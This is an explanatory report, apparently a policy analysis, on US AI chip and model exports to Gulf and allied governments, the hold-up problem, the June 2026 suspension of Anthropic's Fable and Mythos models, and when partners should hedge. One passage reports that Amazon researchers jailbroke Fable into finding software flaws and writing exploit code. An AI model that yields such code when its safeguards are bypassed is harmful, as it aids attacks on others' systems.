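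Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once one side has made an investment that is worth much less in any other use, the other side can demand better terms. Instead of more money, Washington could ask for investment in American factories, a break with a Chinese firm or support on an unrelated issue.

A rival supplier limits the damage. Suppose Chinese chips would also cost 50 but earn only 80. Once the data centre was built, the government could make 30 by using them, so it would pay at most 70 for the American ones.

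| When the supplier sets its terms | Most the partner would pay for the chips | Partner's overall result at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Before the partner builds | 70 | 0 |
| After it builds, with the Chinese supplier still available | 70 | 0 |
| After it builds and drops the Chinese supplier | 95 | −25 |

In this example, building the data centre exposes the partner to a hold-up only if it has also dropped the Chinese supplier. The United States has asked for Chinese suppliers to be dropped in its terms with Gulf partners.

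A government that foresees the problem will build only if it thinks the risk of a hold-up or cut-off is below 20 ÷ 45, or 44 per cent. In the earlier figures, a leader with no abandonments had a 21 per cent chance of failing at least one of two serious tests, and a leader with one abandonment had a 46 per cent chance. So a single abandonment would be just enough to stop the project.

The partner can also put pressure on the supplier. American cloud companies with machines in the Gulf need local land, permits and electricity. CEPA warns that if the United States cannot generate enough power at home and its companies come to rely on Gulf energy to train their models, Saudi Arabia and the UAE will gain "immense long-term leverage". The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift as the "obsolescing bargain", in which a host government offers a foreign company good terms until the company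 has sunk its capital, then demands more. In the 1970s Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi took majority stakes in oil concessions that Western companies had developed.

Host countries get less lasting leverage from chips than they did from oilfields. A seized data centre loses much of its value within a few years, and the supplier regains leverage each time it releases a better chip.

A partner gains leverage from investments it has promised but not yet made. According to Fudan University, the UAE committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade. It can slow those payments if chips stop coming. Money it has already invested in the United States gives Washington leverage, because Washington could freeze it.

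### The Gulf agreements

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, gave up its Chinese partners under American pressure. The pressure grew after 2022 reports that G42 was passing American semiconductors to China, some of which allegedly improved Chinese missiles, according to the American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The Biden administration allowed Microsoft to sell advanced AI technology to the UAE, but G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

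The UAE as a whole gave up less. New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* describes a dual strategy in which G42 satisfied Washington while state-funded bodies kept working with China. A public university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think model on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei supplies much of the national 5G network. Fudan University lists removing Huawei equipment among the conditions the UAE accepted, but the removal evidently did not cover the whole country. The UAE thus kept some ties to a rival supplier, though Chinese models and phone networks are a poor substitute for Nvidia's chips.

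During a visit to the Gulf in May 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would reserve its computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers, and customers would face stricter checks. The UAE also agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Saudi Arabia made its own chip agreements through Humain, a state-backed AI company that had also pledged to drop Chinese investments.

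Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that months after the visit, the American commerce secretary had still not issued any licences under the new framework. Microsoft received new licences in September 2025, and G42 and Humain in November. By late 2026 the main projects had reached very different stages.

| Buyer | Announced | Licensed | Delivered or built |
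|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of investment and spending by 2029 | Equivalent of 60,400 more Nvidia A100 chips in September 2025 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s under earlier licences |
| G42 | 5-gigawatt campus, with a first stage of 1 gigawatt | 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in November 2025, and no licences needed since July 2026 | Two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity |
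| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | AMD systems running by the end of August 2026 |

Humain's licence covered about 6 per cent of the chips it said it would buy, a plan reported in Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026). In October 2026 it announced a smaller programme of about 27,000 Nvidia processors, with larger deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 of the programme's 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The systems reported as live in TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) already serve Humain's customers. G42's first two buildings are finished but still being commissioned, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. They make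 up 4 per cent of the planned campus.

On 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gave the UAE's government, G42, G42's cloud company Core42 and eight American companies access to advanced chips without licences. It justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran and Emirati investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, notes that the UAE became the only country in its new export group that is outside the multilateral control regimes. These reasons fit current-interest theory, since the UAE gained favour because it was useful at the time.

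Approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or win new approval. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) described the offer as unlimited chips in return for becoming American within nine months. Days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

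Washington has asked more of G42 at each stage, starting with a break with China in 2024, then investment in American data centres in 2025 and a change of corporate nationality in 2026. This resembles a hold-up, in which a supplier charges a trapped customer more for the same thing, except that Washington has also offered more each time. April 2027 will be a clearer test because by then G42 should have its first buildings running and the next phase under way, so it will have more to lose by refusing new terms.

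The UAE's friendship with the current administration may be a risk. Freifeld quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A later president could see the UAE's privileges as a favour from Trump and withdraw them, even if the UAE had kept every promise.

### War and the security conditions

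Hosting American computing power also exposed the UAE to entrapment. During the war that began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The Straits Times reports that the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and that Iran's armed forces later named the Abu Dhabi campus as a possible target. Emirati officials are now likely to spread the campus's later phases across the country and are considering air defences and underground halls.

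The attacks raised the cost of the partnership even though the United States had broken no promise. They probably also strengthened the UAE's bargaining position, judging by the reasons Washington gave for the July rule.

Only some of the security conditions serve AI safety. Protecting a data centre against hackers makes it harder for criminals or hostile governments to steal a dangerous model. Checks on customers can stop an unknown group from renting enough computing power to train one, if the operator looks at what customers do as well as where they come from. Excluding China serves safety only to the extent that export controls in general do. Investment in American data centres has no obvious safety purpose.

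The conditions are also vague. When the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised the November 2025 sales, its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said only that they depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute urges Washington to publish these requirements. The American Security Project adds that the bureau responsible for enforcing them lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025. Vague conditions make hold-ups easier, because a buyer will struggle to show that it has met a standard that isn't written down.

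### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Gulf agreements replaced an attempt to set general terms for all countries. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. These ranged from a small group of close allies, which could buy advanced chips almost freely, to countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, which remained barred.

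Most countries fell between these extremes. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains their limits:

- A company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence.
- Each country could import the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington.
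- A trusted cloud company could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one of these countries.

Israel and India complained about their place in this group, which also included Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would drop the rule. The two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May.

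The UAE clearly gained from the repeal. A GB300 does at least twice the work of an H100, so the 35,000 GB300s that G42 could buy in November 2025 provided more computing power than the 50,000 H100s in the basic allowance for an entire country. India's complaint did not keep it from joining Pax Silica nine months after the repeal.

The repeal abandoned none of the middle-group governments, which had lost little from a rule that never took effect. Close allies had more reason to feel let down, if any government did, because they lost their advantage in access. For example, a company that had chosen Norway over Poland for a large data centre because of the Polish cap would no longer have had that reason to prefer Norway.

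But governments can welcome a decision without trusting the state that made it. Mercer's theory predicts this, because observers attribute behavior they like to circumstances. Eighteen months after Washington dropped the old limits, some EU governments were still wary of the San Francisco Declaration because of them.

The repeal was also less complete than it sounded. According to the Federal Register, the worldwide licence requirement remains in the regulations, although the Commerce Department enforces only part of it. Officials could therefore reimpose the requirement on many other countries without writing a new rule.

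Fudan University describes a leaked draft of a new US licensing system that would have sorted chip purchases by size. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have faced the lightest checks. For purchases above 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, eight days after the press reported it. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, feared that Washington meant to use such licences "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

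Within fourteen months, Washington published one tiered system and dropped it, then drafted another and dropped that too. Both reversals favoured buyers, so neither gave them reason to call Washington disloyal, but the repeated changes gave them good reason to doubt that any set of terms would last the lifetime of a data centre.

### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after withdrawing the draft, the Commerce Department opened the main phase of the American AI Exports Program, which an executive order had created in July 2025. It invited groups of American companies to propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Some consortia offer a complete package to any buyer, while others form to supply part of a package for a particular deal. The commerce secretary selects the consortia after consulting the secretaries of state and energy, among others.

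The programme reassures buyers in three limited ways. Official selection shows that the current administration wants the sale to happen. According to Fudan University, the programme also spares buyers from assembling a system from many suppliers' parts. Selected projects can also seek American government loans and guarantees. A loan is the strongest reassurance, because cutting off the buyer would put repayment of American public money at risk.

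None of this commits a later administration to allow deliveries, because the packages remain subject to American export controls and licensing rules. Government political-risk insurance normally covers investors against acts by the host government, so it does not protect the host against decisions made in Washington.

A complete American package may also deepen the hold-up problem. New Lines Institute argues that the export strategy aims to make other countries depend on American technology before China can supply an alternative. A buyer that has trained its engineers on Nvidia's software and built its public services on American models would find Chinese chips less useful. In the worked example, if Chinese chips earned the partner 60 instead of 80, the most it would pay for American chips after building would rise from 70 to 90.

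### Protection against a cut-off

A partner can reduce its exposure in several ways. The table applies them to the same data centre.

| Protection | Partner's result if Washington cuts supply |
|---|---|
| None | −25 |
| A contract that pays 15 in compensation | −10 |
| Half the chips already installed and paid for | −2.5 |
| Building in five equal stages, with the cut-off in the first | −5 |

A contract is the simplest protection to write but probably the hardest to enforce. The seller is usually a company, and export contracts commonly excuse the seller if its government forbids delivery. The buyer would then have to seek compensation from Washington, which would probably require a separate agreement between governments.

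If such an agreement paid 15 after a cut-off, a partner that saw a 46 per cent chance of being cut off could expect to gain about 6 instead of taking a small loss. Credible compensation could therefore offset the damage from one past abandonment. But unless a third party held the money, the partner would still depend on the government that had just broken its word to pay.

Government agreements protect buyers against trouble at the supplier, but less so against Congress. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals would survive because they rested on agreements between governments. Hancock also reports that lawmakers used the upheaval to press for several chip-control bills. Fudan University describes another bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would stop chipmakers from exporting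 powerful chips until they had met American demand. A foreign buyer could then lose its place in the queue because of a shortage it had not caused.

Chips in the partner's own country do the most to limit the damage from a sudden cut-off, because they are already generating revenue by then. The protection is strongest when the partner owns the chips, employs engineers who can run them and keeps spare parts. It is weaker when an American company holds the administrator passwords. Some hardware that could make safety pledges verifiable would also weaken it. For example, a secure processor that refused unauthorised work would let Washington disable the chips remotely if Washington alone controlled the processor's rules.

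Building in stages limits how much the partner can lose at once and gives the supplier a reason to keep to the agreed terms. Suppose the supplier earns a profit of 3 on each of five stages and could extract an extra 5 by raising its terms during one of them. If it did so in the first stage, the partner would stop building and the supplier would lose 12 in later profits. In the last stage it would lose nothing. A partner that expects the supplier to raise its terms then will not build the last stage. That makes the fourth stage the last one, and the same reasoning can rule out every earlier stage too. Building in stages therefore works best when neither side knows which stage will be the last.

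The Abu Dhabi campus already has some of this protection, since G42 has finished 200 of a planned 5,000 megawatts. Power supply is harder to build in small steps. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The country can use power plants that its cities will need anyway whatever Washington does, but plants that only the campus needs would stand idle without chips.

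## The June 2026 suspension of American AI models

Users can lose access to an American AI model on the day Washington decides to stop it, as happened with Anthropic's two strongest models on Friday 12 June 2026.

The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only three days earlier. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable was for the general public, and smaller AI systems blocked requests to it that seemed to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations that used it to defend computer systems. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Anthropic had before June given Mythos models to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water.

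### The order and the reasons for it

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. The company's older models stayed available.

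Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that a jailbreak would give the public the abilities that only Mythos's vetted users were supposed to have. The Trump adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks added that the government issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

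Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, Dawn reports. The administration had this concern before the jailbreak. A couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), it had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had withdrawn that access without needing the threat.

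Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen the jailbreak used to find a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It later tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they found the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

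The company ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. The tests weaken the claim that this jailbreak gave foreigners something they could not get elsewhere, but they don't resolve the broader worry. Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would probably find a general jailbreak eventually. The two sides disagreed about how much of that risk to accept and who should decide.

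Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process. The Commerce Department instead used its export-control powers, including one aimed at military intelligence users in named countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for applying that power to every foreigner in the world. The law firm adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and on 18 June members of Congress asked for its factual basis in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

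### What allies asked for at the G7

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, sought an exemption for British people and companies. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), which reproduces a New York Post story, quotes an American official who called an exemption for any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who put Britain's chances at zero. The refusal must have frustrated British officials, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release.

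At the opening dinner, other delegations suggested to Lutnick a broader scheme in which Washington would give selected "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. On the last day, the leaders promised closer coordination on the risks of advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The leaders were still discussing the access scheme when the summit ended.

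President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington (The National, 2026). But *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) found little sign of a rift at the leaders' closed-door lunch with AI executives, based on interviews and readouts from five people who attended. The participants united around competition with China.

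Starmer's request fits Henry's account, in which allies care most about whether Washington will meet their own needs. Starmer asked for an exemption for Britain, which would have done nothing for Germany or Japan. The "trusted partners" idea was more collective, but it too would have left some countries out.

Washington was using the phrase "trusted partners" before it adopted the idea. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another American developer, evidently OpenAI, limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

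Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, less than nineteen days after it had disappeared. Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refused harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for testing. Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over when its remaining Mythos partners, domestic and foreign, could return, so officials still had a say in which foreign organisations got the model even though the licence requirement had gone.

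### Safety measure or abandonment

The order could count as abandonment whatever its motive, because abandonment depends on what a state led its partner to expect. Britain, Japan and South Korea had signed the Pax Silica declaration, which included a loose American promise of access to AI technology. They therefore had some reason to expect that American models would stay available, or at least that Washington would warn them first.

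Partners still need to know the motive so they can judge when to expect another cut-off. Several facts support the government's account. Washington did not ask foreign governments for trade concessions in return for access. It told Anthropic what would end the controls, and lifted them once the company dealt with the jailbreak. City AM reports that the original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether, not to target Britain or Europe.

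Other features of the suspension suggest that the American government gave little weight to its allies' needs. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who wanted the models locked down until the government's defences were stronger. Allied hospitals and power companies also had defences to repair, and some had been using Mythos models to do so. The exemption of 26 June restored access for American defenders first.

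Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company" and describes its foreign customers as "collateral damage". A White House official denied that the suspension was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

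American law made it harder for allies to tell whether the suspension was a safety measure or an attempt to keep a good tool for Americans. The Commerce Department has broad powers over exports but no general power to recall an AI model from the American market. A safety order issued under export law therefore has to be written as a ban on foreigners, even when officials want to stop everyone from using the model. An order meant only to keep the model for Americans would use the same law and much the same wording. Allies could tell the two apart more easily if Congress created a power to suspend a model for all users, with published reasons.

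Using the method of the earlier worked example, a partner can treat the episode as three pieces of evidence. The partner starts out 80 per cent sure that the United States is reliable, then estimates how often a reliable supplier and an unreliable one would have taken each step. The rates in the table are invented to show the reasoning.

| What the partner sees | Reliable supplier would do this | Unreliable supplier would do this | Belief that the supplier is reliable |
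|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 80% |
| A cut-off for all foreigners after a safety scare | 50% | 70% | 74% |
| The supplier's own firms get access back first | 40% | 80% | 59% |
| Access returns for everyone after a fix | 80% | 50% | 70% |

The partner ends up somewhat warier, raising its estimate of the chance of abandonment at the next serious test from 12 to 16 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the second step. A partner who thought that any government would serve its own firms first would learn nothing from that step, and its trust would end at 82 per cent, slightly higher than before. Two ministries could therefore follow the same events closely and draw opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

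A buyer who blamed the feud and thought Washington was punishing one company could switch to another American developer. That looked less safe after 26 June, when a second developer's newest models also went to selected partners first.

### What allies said and what they paid for

European politicians called the order a "kill switch", but most of the programmes that would reduce European dependence were older than the order.

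| Government | Response in June | Measures and when they began |
|---|---|---|
| France | Macron said France would not buy models that Washington could switch off overnight | €655 million of extra public money for AI, announced on 16 June |
| Germany | Merz asked for coordination | €125 million for new AI laboratories, launched in May |
| Austria | Proposed that the EU host Anthropic | None announced with the proposal |
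| United Kingdom | Sought an exemption, and ministers called for "sovereign" AI | None announced with the request |
| European Commission | Said such measures should not discriminate against partners | A technological sovereignty package, unveiled on 3 June |

France went furthest. Its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced the €655 million four days after the order and said the country could not depend on partners that could cut off access, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). The money runs to 2030 and is modest compared with the revenue of the companies it is meant to replace. It equals about six days of Anthropic's revenue, at the rate of nearly $47 billion a year given in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). France will also give a chatbot based on models from the French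 company Mistral to a million civil servants, after a trial with 10,000.

Lecornu also said that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace the American data-analysis firm Palantir with a French rival, ChapsVision. He cited the Anthropic cut-off as a reason, which makes this the clearest case of distrust spreading from one American product to another. But the agency can hardly have chosen a new supplier in four days, so ministers had probably been preparing the decision already, and the order gave them a good moment to announce it. Landauro reports in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* that the change is likely to take several years and that Palantir considers its contract, renewed at the end of 2025, still fully in force.

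Germany had less to lose in June because it had never had access to Mythos. Its laboratory programme was already meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese technology (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Germany, France and the Netherlands had also begun moving public bodies off Microsoft's services before the order, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

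Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Proell, suggested in a letter released in late June that the EU explore bringing Anthropic to Europe. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* dismissed the idea as unrealistic, citing the company's patriotic outlook and the risk of retaliation from Washington. Moving to Europe might not help anyway, since American export rules already cover equipment made in the Netherlands and chips made in Taiwan. Still, the letter is evidence of Austria's motive. The Next Web (2026) observes that Austria put guaranteed access ahead of European ownership, so it evidently trusted the American company more than the American government.

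British ministers concluded that Britain needed its own AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the restrictions showed why, and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, said he wanted faster innovation at home, but neither statement included a budget.

Canada already has a developer of advanced models, Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the G7 gathering that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. The order did not stop Canadian public bodies from using older American models. It did not cover Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, for example, which the government of Alberta had been using to search its systems for vulnerabilities.

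The European Commission's first response was mild. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the security risks a shared challenge and said that measures to contain them "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The Commission then held talks with Washington on restoring European access. Its sovereignty package, which targets €422 billion of investment over a decade, looks like the largest hedge by far. Yet the Commission had not settled how to finance it, and Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra argued that American pressure had led the Commission to weaken its plans for buying European.

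Even Mistral, Europe's best-known alternative to American models, depends partly on American money. In July, Microsoft agreed to invest billions of dollars in expanding Mistral's infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft invests billions in European AI expansion of Mistral* (2026). The deal gave European customers data centres in France that are not entirely under American control, which protects them against some cut-offs, but it also gave Microsoft a large interest in Mistral's success.

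### The June accessions

Pax Silica held its second summit in Washington while the order was still in force. In the week of 23 June, its American head, Jacob Helberg, announced that the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were to sign the same week. Estonia became an observer on 25 June, and its foreign minister spoke of an opportunity to advance technology and cooperation (Estonian Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026).

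Washington had just cut these governments off from the most capable AI available, and they joined its AI initiative anyway, but much of the decision came before the order. NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China* reports that EU ambassadors were due to approve joining on 3 June, and lists Greece as an existing member by then. Germany and the Netherlands had pushed for EU membership in the weeks before. The June events therefore show only that the order did not make governments reverse a decision they had already taken, which is weaker evidence against the idea that partners punish unreliability than the timing suggests.

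France would have been a better test because it was undecided. Before the order, the French government wanted to know whether Pax Silica would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and foreign investment screening, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The National's 25 June list of members does not include France, but its absence cannot be attributed to the order because its doubts came first.

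The two theories differ over what should have happened in June and afterwards.

| | Reputation theory | Current-interest theory | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' first response | They call Washington undependable and draw back | They complain, then bargain for access | Macron and others complained, and allies bargained |
| Candidates for Pax Silica | They delay or ask for new guarantees | They join if they still need American technology | They joined on schedule |
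| Spending on alternatives | New money, which continues after access returns | Little change, since everyone knew of the dependence | New French money; the German and EU programmes began earlier |
| After the controls end | Partners stay cautious | Partners return to normal | Some EU governments objected to loose terms in the November declaration |

Current-interest theory better explains the accessions and the bargaining. On 24 June the leaders of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Britain also affirmed their "unwavering commitment" to the transatlantic bond in the UK government's *E5 Leaders' Statement* (2026), so the quarrel over AI had not visibly weakened military ties. Reputation theory better explains the French measures, because Lecornu gave the cut-off as his reason. The November objections are weaker evidence for it, because the precedent in the reports was the older American limits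 on chips, and polls had shown European trust falling sharply before the order.

The accessions are also weak evidence against reputation theory because signing commits a member to almost nothing. The EU's conditions are more revealing. Agence Europe reports that the Commission joined on the understanding that an earlier EU–US statement guaranteed its access to advanced semiconductors, and that it intended to ask Washington to confirm that no export restrictions would apply. The EU had foreseen a cut-off of chips rather than models. If, after 12 June, it had demanded the same guarantee for models, that would have been good evidence that the order had changed its view of Washington.

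Partners also had no comparable alternative to American AI. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic institute ifo, estimated that Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, against 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought open Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses but that no country was close enough to the United States in AI to make Washington reconsider. When partners have so little choice, as with export controls, their joining a coalition is poor evidence that they trust the United States.

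The suspension was also too brief to do much harm. Customers had been using the model for only three days, too short a time for most of them to have built anything important on it, and they got it back before slower effects could appear. A hospital that had run its records on Fable for two years would have learned far more about its dependence. The research firm Gartner, also cited by Axios, called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using and warned that it probably would not be the last, so a later cut-off may show how much long-term customers depend on these models.

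Although the suspension was short, it seems to have changed what French politicians were willing to say and spend. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that European dependence was "something that we have always known, but never really felt". If Wachter is right, the order taught governments little about American character or interests. Both theories would then miss part of what happened, because they explain changes in governments' behaviour by changes in what governments believe. In France, candidates from across the political spectrum took up the call for independence ahead of the 2027 presidential election, so the reaction may outlast the order by a year or more.

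## When a partner should hedge with a rival supplier

French ministers responded to the June suspension by funding domestic suppliers. Other governments could buy from China instead, or keep relying on Washington. Adding a second supplier costs money and may anger the first, and the new supplier may do the job badly, so a low opinion of American reliability doesn't justify it alone.

### Hedging, balancing and diversification

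Political scientists took the word "hedging" from finance and used it mainly to describe how South-east Asian governments dealt with a rising China. Evelyn Goh, in *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005), described these governments as cultivating a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. Kuik Cheng-Chwee, in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), emphasised that when stakes and uncertainty are both high, a state pursues several policies with opposing effects so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. His cases, Malaysia and Singapore, sought to profit from China's rise through trade and kept defence ties with the United States in case that rise turned dangerous.

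Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015) that scholars were using the word "hedging" too loosely. Nearly every Asian state trades with both the United States and China, and doing so involves little sacrifice. Lim and Cooper reserved the term for conduct that leaves the great powers unsure which side a state would take in a conflict. Such a state gains autonomy but gives its protector a reason to do less for it.

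A state that balances builds up arms or alliances against a power it fears, and a state that switches sides gives up one partner for another. A hedger keeps its main partner but prepares in case that partner fails it. Ordinary diversification is harder to distinguish from hedging because it can involve the same purchases. A useful test is whether the government would still buy from the second supplier if it were certain the first would never cut it off. If it would, perhaps because the second is cheaper, it is diversifying.

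France's plan to replace Palantir with a French firm is hedging only in the broad sense of keeping a second option. It doesn't meet Lim and Cooper's standard, because nobody in Washington will conclude from it that France might side with Beijing. The difference matters because a supplier is more likely to punish a partner whose loyalty it doubts.

### The threshold

Let p be the chance of a cut-off and L the loss it would cause. Without a hedge, the partner expects to lose pL. A hedge costs h whatever happens and covers a share s of the loss. It also brings a chance q that the main supplier will punish the partner, at a cost of E. With the hedge, the partner expects to lose

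h + qE + p(1 − s)L.

It should hedge if this is less than pL, which is true when

p > (h + qE)/(sL).

Suppose a cut-off would cost a partner 100, and a hedge costing 4 would cover 60 per cent of that. If the supplier would not punish hedging, the hedge is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off is above 4 ÷ 60, or 7 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a punishment costing 20, the expected cost of hedging rises to 10 and the threshold to 10 ÷ 60, or 17 per cent. Some of the risk estimates in the earlier worked examples are above 17 per cent and others are below it.

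| What the partner has seen | Estimated chance of a cut-off | Hedge if nobody punishes it (7%) | Hedge if the supplier might (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abandonment | 12% | Yes | No |
| A low-stakes partner dropped | 14% | Yes | No |
| The June 2026 suspension | 16% | Yes | No, narrowly |
| An important partner dropped | 28% | Yes | Yes |

A partner that can hedge without angering anyone should do so, even if its supplier has never abandoned a partner. If hedging could bring punishment, the supplier's record changes the decision only when it has abandoned an important partner. Abandoning a poor and distant partner slightly lowers other partners' trust but doesn't change what they do, so polls could show real damage to a state's reputation while its partners kept buying from it.

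The formula leaves out the bargaining power a buyer gains from a second supplier. In the data-centre example, dropping the Chinese supplier raised the most a government would pay for American chips from 70 to 95. If the better terms from keeping a second supplier were worth 2 on average, the threshold would fall from 17 to 13 per cent, and even the loss of a low-stakes partner would then justify a hedge. No ministry can estimate its risks closely enough to distinguish 13 per cent from 17, so the rule is more useful for showing which facts matter than for settling a close case.

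### Hedging without a theory of reputation

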